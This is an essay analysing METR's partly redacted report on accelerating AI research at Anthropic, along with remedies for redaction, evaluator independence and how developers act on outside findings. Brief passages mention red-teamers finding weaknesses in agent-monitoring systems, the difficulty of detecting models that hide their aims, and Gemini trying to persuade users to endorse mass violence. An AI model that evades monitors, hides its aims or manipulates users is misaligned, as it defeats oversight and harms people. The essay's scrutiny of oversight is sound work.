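| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark estimate of 1.9, its range and the results of other analyses | A wide range of other evidence for acceleration |
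| AI causes most of the current acceleration | A guess of about 80 per cent | METR's main reasons |
| No bottleneck is clearly holding progress back | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The estimate of speed depends least on the missing evidence. A reader who ignores everything METR saw in private still has a published estimate of 1.9, close to METR's overall judgement of 2, but has to trust Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside the company can use. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. One could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm that the published figure follows from a fixed set of hidden scores, but it could not confirm a judgement that METR based on interviews.

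Readers have to take much more on trust about the cause of the acceleration and its bottlenecks. These findings also matter more for predicting what comes next. The acceleration could compound if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, but Anthropic's progress might slow down again if it came mainly from a few good ideas by its staff.

Cotra's estimate of the consequences shows how the missing data limit outsiders. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute 1 unit a year, total progress was 2. To double that to 4 while computing power still adds 1, methods have to contribute 3, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra puts the required increase at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

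Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so speeding up the researchers' work by a factor of *L* speeds up discovery by the square root of *L*. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then require the work to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

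That power of ½ is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. For a threefold improvement in methods, the researchers' work has to speed up by a factor of 3 to the power 1/*a*, where *a* measures how much their work matters compared with computing power. That factor is nine if *a* is 0.5, about five if it is 0.7, and about 39 if it is 0.3. METR saw internal data on staff, computing power and the use of AI, which might help to narrow this range, but other researchers can only try different guesses.

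### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but defends all the redactions on the single ground that the information is highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

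Byrne (2026) asks for a confidential copy by 11 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a reply sent the same day. Byrne accepts that there is a case for keeping commercial secrets out of a public report, but argues that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. That is a strong answer to White's reason, since members of Parliament do not build competing models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but White does not discuss confidential disclosure in the letter. Byrne also writes that Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

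### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before METR's report, Cotra argued in a personal essay that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Researchers don't yet share an understanding of how likely people are to lose control of AI, what companies are doing about it, or how well those efforts work. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less time confirming companies' claims and more time producing evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had judged hard scientific questions correctly.

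Cotra gives three reasons to publish the evidence behind a review. First, companies need to know what their rivals do in enough detail to try it on their own systems, and they learn this mainly from published work because private sharing is legally and socially difficult. Second, outside scientists need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain from faster development than a company's employees do. Third, publication lets people judge the evaluators. If evaluators release only a verdict, a developer can hire a friendly or incompetent one without anyone noticing.

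The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from published reports and Anthropic is trying to prevent that. They may have different information in mind. The public is safer if a rival copies a better way of monitoring models for misbehaviour, but may be less safe if it copies a faster way of training them. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for much of the evidence METR probably used in November, which concerned how the company makes progress. It would be a poor reason to withhold evidence about safeguards, except where the details would help somebody bypass them.

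Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's August report on an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR could. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret its findings. Even so, Cotra accepted its main conclusions within a day and called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. But Cotra knows the people who did the work, and so has a reason to trust them that most readers lack.

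### Listing what is missing

Developers and reviewers have options between publishing a review in full and publishing only its verdict. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, so developers and reviewers could still adopt any of these options.

The simplest way to help readers judge such a review is to list the redactions. METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Lucas Sato gave a shorter list for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR had left out details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of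 this affected the conclusions. A reader who believes him can treat the GPT-5 evaluation as practically complete. Readers of the November report, by contrast, can learn from the table that some conclusions depend on evidence they can't see, but they can't judge how strong that evidence is.

Reviewers could make such a list more useful by publishing two estimates, one based only on the public evidence and one on all the evidence. For example, METR could state what share of the acceleration it would have attributed to AI without the redacted material. If that share were also near 80 per cent, readers would have little reason to worry about the redactions. If it were 40 per cent, they would know that half of METR's figure depended on evidence they could not check.

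A list of what was withheld can also reveal secrets. METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Its confidentiality policy warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information. If METR wrote "we saw nothing about new architectures" in nine reports and omitted the sentence from the tenth, competitors would conclude that it had seen something about them for the tenth. Reviewers can reduce this risk by using the same broad categories every time, but these also give other readers less information.

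### A second reviewer

Another body could read the complete evidence and publish its own verdict. METR did this in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage, reading the unredacted text and describing the redactions in its review. For the November assessment, someone else would have to review METR's work in the same way.

The value of a second opinion depends on how reliable the reviewers are. On the clearest questions in *TASTE*, the agreement between researchers implied that each was right about 87 per cent of the time. If a reader starts with no opinion on a yes-or-no question, one such reviewer's verdict justifies about 87 per cent confidence, and an independent second reviewer who agrees raises this to about 98 per cent. On ordinary questions, where the implied accuracy was 62 per cent, two verdicts that agree justify only about 73 per cent confidence.

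The second reviewer should also judge whether the developer had good reason to withhold the evidence, which is a separate question from whether the conclusion is right. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess this for Anthropic's February report, which relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. To make that judgment, a reviewer needs to know what competitors know, because redacting something that every large developer has already discovered protects no secret. Few people outside the large developers have that knowledge.

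A second verdict also adds little if the developer can control both verdicts. In October, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters investigation into how the two companies tried to restrict what evaluators publish. Anthropic admitted that it approved reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. METR's newer terms with Anthropic don't give the company a veto, and a second reviewer would need the same protection.

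### Showing the evidence only to governments

Byrne proposes this course in a second letter. Mowshowitz wants the United States Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else it knows. The company would then be legally required to hand these over, whether or not it wanted to.

Officials who have read the evidence can act on it even if the public never sees it. They can call witnesses, propose laws or ask a technical body for advice. Members of Parliament would probably need such advice, because METR's own specialists disagreed about parts of the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it would also need permission to read the report.

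The public would learn less. If a committee read the report and announced that METR's main conclusions were sound, readers would have a second opinion from a body that doesn't sell AI. If the committee said nothing, readers couldn't tell whether the evidence had reassured, confused or alarmed its members. A government that agrees to confidentiality should therefore agree in advance to publish a short finding on each main conclusion.

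### Publishing later

Commercial secrets lose value as competitors catch up, so Anthropic could promise to release the redacted parts of the November report after, say, a year, except anything that would still help an attacker. White's letter includes no such promise. METR could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text now, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had edited it.

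Publishing the withheld evidence later would let outsiders check METR's reasoning, and knowing this would give reviewers a reason to be careful. Readers could also see whether a developer had redacted only real secrets or embarrassing facts too, and decide how far to trust its next redactions. But the release date has to be fixed in advance, because a developer that could postpone it would be most tempted to do so when the evidence was damaging.

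If METR is right, Anthropic would make about two years of progress at its old rate during the year before anyone else could examine the evidence, and more if the acceleration compounds. Lawmakers deciding now whether to slow AI research would have to rely on METR's judgement or get the evidence in confidence.

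## Whether reviewers are independent and whether their findings have effect

Until outsiders can read the evidence Anthropic redacted, they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That is reasonable only if METR could have published a harsher verdict without much harm to itself. Even honest reviewers may give a developer the benefit of the doubt if they depend on its goodwill. And a completely independent review achieves little if the developer ignores it.

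### Six ways to influence a reviewer

A developer can choose the reviewer, pay it, control its access, set the scope of its work, hire its staff or become friendly with them. Closing off one of these leaves the others open. METR sets out its rules on money and conflicts of interest on its website, and its reports add some detail about the rest:

| Influence | How it could soften a review | How METR handles it |
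|---|---|---|
| Choice | The developer picks someone it expects to be lenient | METR can refuse work but can't make a developer accept a review |
| Payment | The reviewer wants another contract | It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, but uses their models free |
| Access | A harsh reviewer may not get back in | It negotiates terms with each developer, which no law obliges the developer to renew |
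| Scope | The review covers only what the developer expects to pass | It states the limits of each review and also runs assessments of its own design |
| Hiring | The reviewer hopes for a job | It disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic |
| Social ties | Criticism would strain friendships | It acknowledges that some staff have strong ties to developers' employees |

METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure makes readers aware of a conflict but doesn't remove it.

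### Payment and free use of models

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some decline. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for the market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

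A reviewer paid a flat fee earns nothing extra for a good verdict but may still want next year's contract. If an annual review pays $500,000 and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, that report would cost the reviewer $150,000 in expected income.

METR avoids this by relying mainly on donations, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. Its funders include charitable foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR doesn't need developers' fees. It does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations, research and engineering. A reviewer has to run a model to test it, but free use for other work is closer to a payment. METR could publish the value of what each company gives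 it, so that readers could judge how much it would lose by falling out with one.

Anthropic has also chosen a reviewer with which it has a much larger commercial relationship. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluations. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code.

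Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither exists yet. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much business it would lose if the relationship ended. A company of Accenture's size could survive the loss, but the managers responsible for the Anthropic account might still have strong reasons to keep Anthropic happy.

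### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges makes the most detailed public case that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and has worked from a research centre that also houses some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, because an accountant normally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated.

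Gyges also finds an indirect funding link between METR and Anthropic. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invest in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. If the $71 million includes this $10 million, about a seventh of it came from the programme. METR could probably survive losing that much, so this link seems less worrying than the social ties.

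Gyges also objects that METR is much smaller than Anthropic, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic employs thousands.

METR does not seem to have answered Gyges directly, but its record answers part of the criticism by showing that a small team can find serious faults if it picks the right subject. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents on its own computers, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. METR has also published unfavorable verdicts on Anthropic's work, including that the company's August case on misalignment was "far from adequate".

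These examples show that METR is willing to criticise developers, but readers can't see any criticism it left out. In its report on AI agents inside four companies, METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It also objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and let companies leave the exercise silently. These choices all favoured the companies, though each may have been sensible in a pilot that needed companies to volunteer. METR stands by its conclusions.

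The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is harder to answer, because only a law could remove that power, not METR itself. To address the social ties, Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results. METR could easily afford this.

### Reviewers who might take a job with the developer

METR helped write AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules miss many ordinary conflicts of interest.

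Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether they work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman also found that the checklist for METR's report on the four companies, which included OpenAI, did not mention that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI.

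Scientific journals generally ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule and remove anyone who discusses a job with the developer during a review. This would be awkward in a field with so few specialists, but METR could at least keep such a person from helping to draw the conclusions.

Paying reviewers more would make developers' job offers less tempting. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. But developers can also offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary.

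Investments can create conflicts too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now evaluates OpenAI from the inside. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI might reasonably worry about a rival's influence, which would be more likely to make a review too harsh than too lenient.

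### Becoming part of the company

Evaluators placed inside a company get better evidence, but they also have more reason to like the people they are judging. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

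Chiodo also believes that auditors mainly need access to people, so keeping them out of the building would create a different problem. Anthropic answers that its embedded evaluators can publish what they find, and that it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Reviewers' independence has had one substantial test so far. In November, after working inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's public account had understated how fast its research was accelerating. METR's staff were evidently still able to contradict the company. But their stay was short, and friendships with company staff may affect reviewers' judgment more after two years.

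Rotating evaluators could help keep them independent. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's financial audit has to hand over to another partner after five years. An accounting firm also can't audit a listed company for a year if a member of its audit team leaves to become that company's finance chief. AI evaluators could rotate more often, and have somebody who has never worked at the developer approve the final report. The drawback of frequent rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn how the company works.

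### The accord's missing definition

The White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the safety controls, give it a narrow scope and publish its favourable report. Another company could commission a far stricter review, and both would have met the same commitment.

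Avani Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent quality review. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules, but the gap in the accord is real. Reviewers of the rules should check that any accreditation tests the skills needed to examine advanced models and doesn't simply favour established assurance firms.

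### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

No experiment has tested what makes reviewers of AI developers more honest. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories and randomly picked 233 to follow new rules, while the others continued as before. For the 233 factories:

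- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- other technical staff visited some of the factories to repeat the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, ordinary auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

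Across the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, which would bring the rate down to about 6 per cent. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reports, made the largest reductions.

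The researchers changed several rules together, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributed. The results are stronger evidence for the whole package than for random assignment or central payment alone.

### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that developers shouldn't both choose and pay their reviewers. Illinois will let them do both from 2028. Instead, a public body could assign auditors, and a fund financed by a compulsory charge on the largest developers could pay them. Donors fund METR, which removes most of the payment problem, but developers still decide whether to give METR access.

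Repeat checks should also work for factual claims. A second team could rerun some of the tests, reread a sample of transcripts or visit the office to see whether a filter is on. If it rechecked one review in five and always noticed a false report, an auditor who falsified four reports would have a 59 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁴). That would give an auditor who wanted future work good reason to be honest.

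Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Instruments can measure particles in smoke, but none exists for measuring whether a model hides its aims. Honest reviewers may disagree about that, so a bonus for "accuracy" might only reward agreement with whoever rechecks their work. Repeat measurements also wouldn't reveal an unflattering claim that a reviewer chose to omit.

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of auditors, whereas a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models and few outsiders can evaluate those models. A random draw might pick a reviewer who had just left the developer under review or lacked the necessary skills. The public body would have to remove unsuitable candidates first, and sometimes only one might remain.

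The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them or shut them down. Accurate reports gave the regulator better reason to act, which probably explains much of the fall in pollution. Most reviews of AI developers go to the developer and the public, and neither has to act on them.

### How developers respond to outside findings

The largest study of whether evaluators' findings are acted on is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings about leading models and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on them.

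Most findings did not require a response. Using the developers' own published safety frameworks, the researchers identified 211 that reported a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a response that was specific, proportionate to the risk and publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

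They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86 per cent figure may overstate the share of serious findings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the change without crediting the outsider. If SecureBio alone had described how OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra before release, the study's method would have counted the correction as no response. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of the 179 serious findings (43 per cent) would still have led to no proportionate response.

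If a developer doesn't disclose whether it has fixed a published weakness, customers can't tell whether the weakness still exists. Other researchers may waste time retesting it, or assume that someone has dealt with it.

Outside findings sometimes produce large changes. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, reports that the research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when users made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gives this account to explain a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it has an interest in showing that the work succeeded.

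### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. METR was among the outsiders who reviewed the company's attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR's own table counts eight:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, all | Adopted, urgent |
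|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Reducing the risk | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed.

Some of the changes improved the evidence. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the training data to better prepare the model for such questions.

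OpenAI didn't fully answer the most important question, which was what result would have counted as too dangerous. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model's abilities as "High", the level that matters under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement based on many kinds of evidence. After METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Better tests are less useful to an outsider who doesn't know what score would have stopped the release.

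OpenAI had also limited the scope of the review. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and mainly those about testing the model's abilities. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with a confidential draft, but it did not change its conclusions.

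A narrow scope makes a high adoption rate easier to achieve, because a company can rule out expensive recommendations before anyone makes them. So the share of recommendations adopted is a poor measure of a review's value. A better measure is whether the review changed the risk estimate or the decision to release the model.

### Changing the report or changing the decision

METR's reviews of Anthropic have clearly affected what the company writes. In March, Anthropic gave METR a revised version of its sabotage report, and METR (2026) expected the public version to change to match it. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". After reviewing the text with Anthropic's expected corrections, METR had no remaining objection to how the company presented the evidence.

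The corrected report still had a weakness in its argument. METR pointed out in both versions of its review that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers completely, and that this could be dangerous too. By November, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate.

Companies can correct a sentence much more easily than they can delay a model or rebuild a safeguard. The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend borrowing formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A rule could require every large developer to do the same by a fixed date, and let the reviewer return to test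 whether each fix works.
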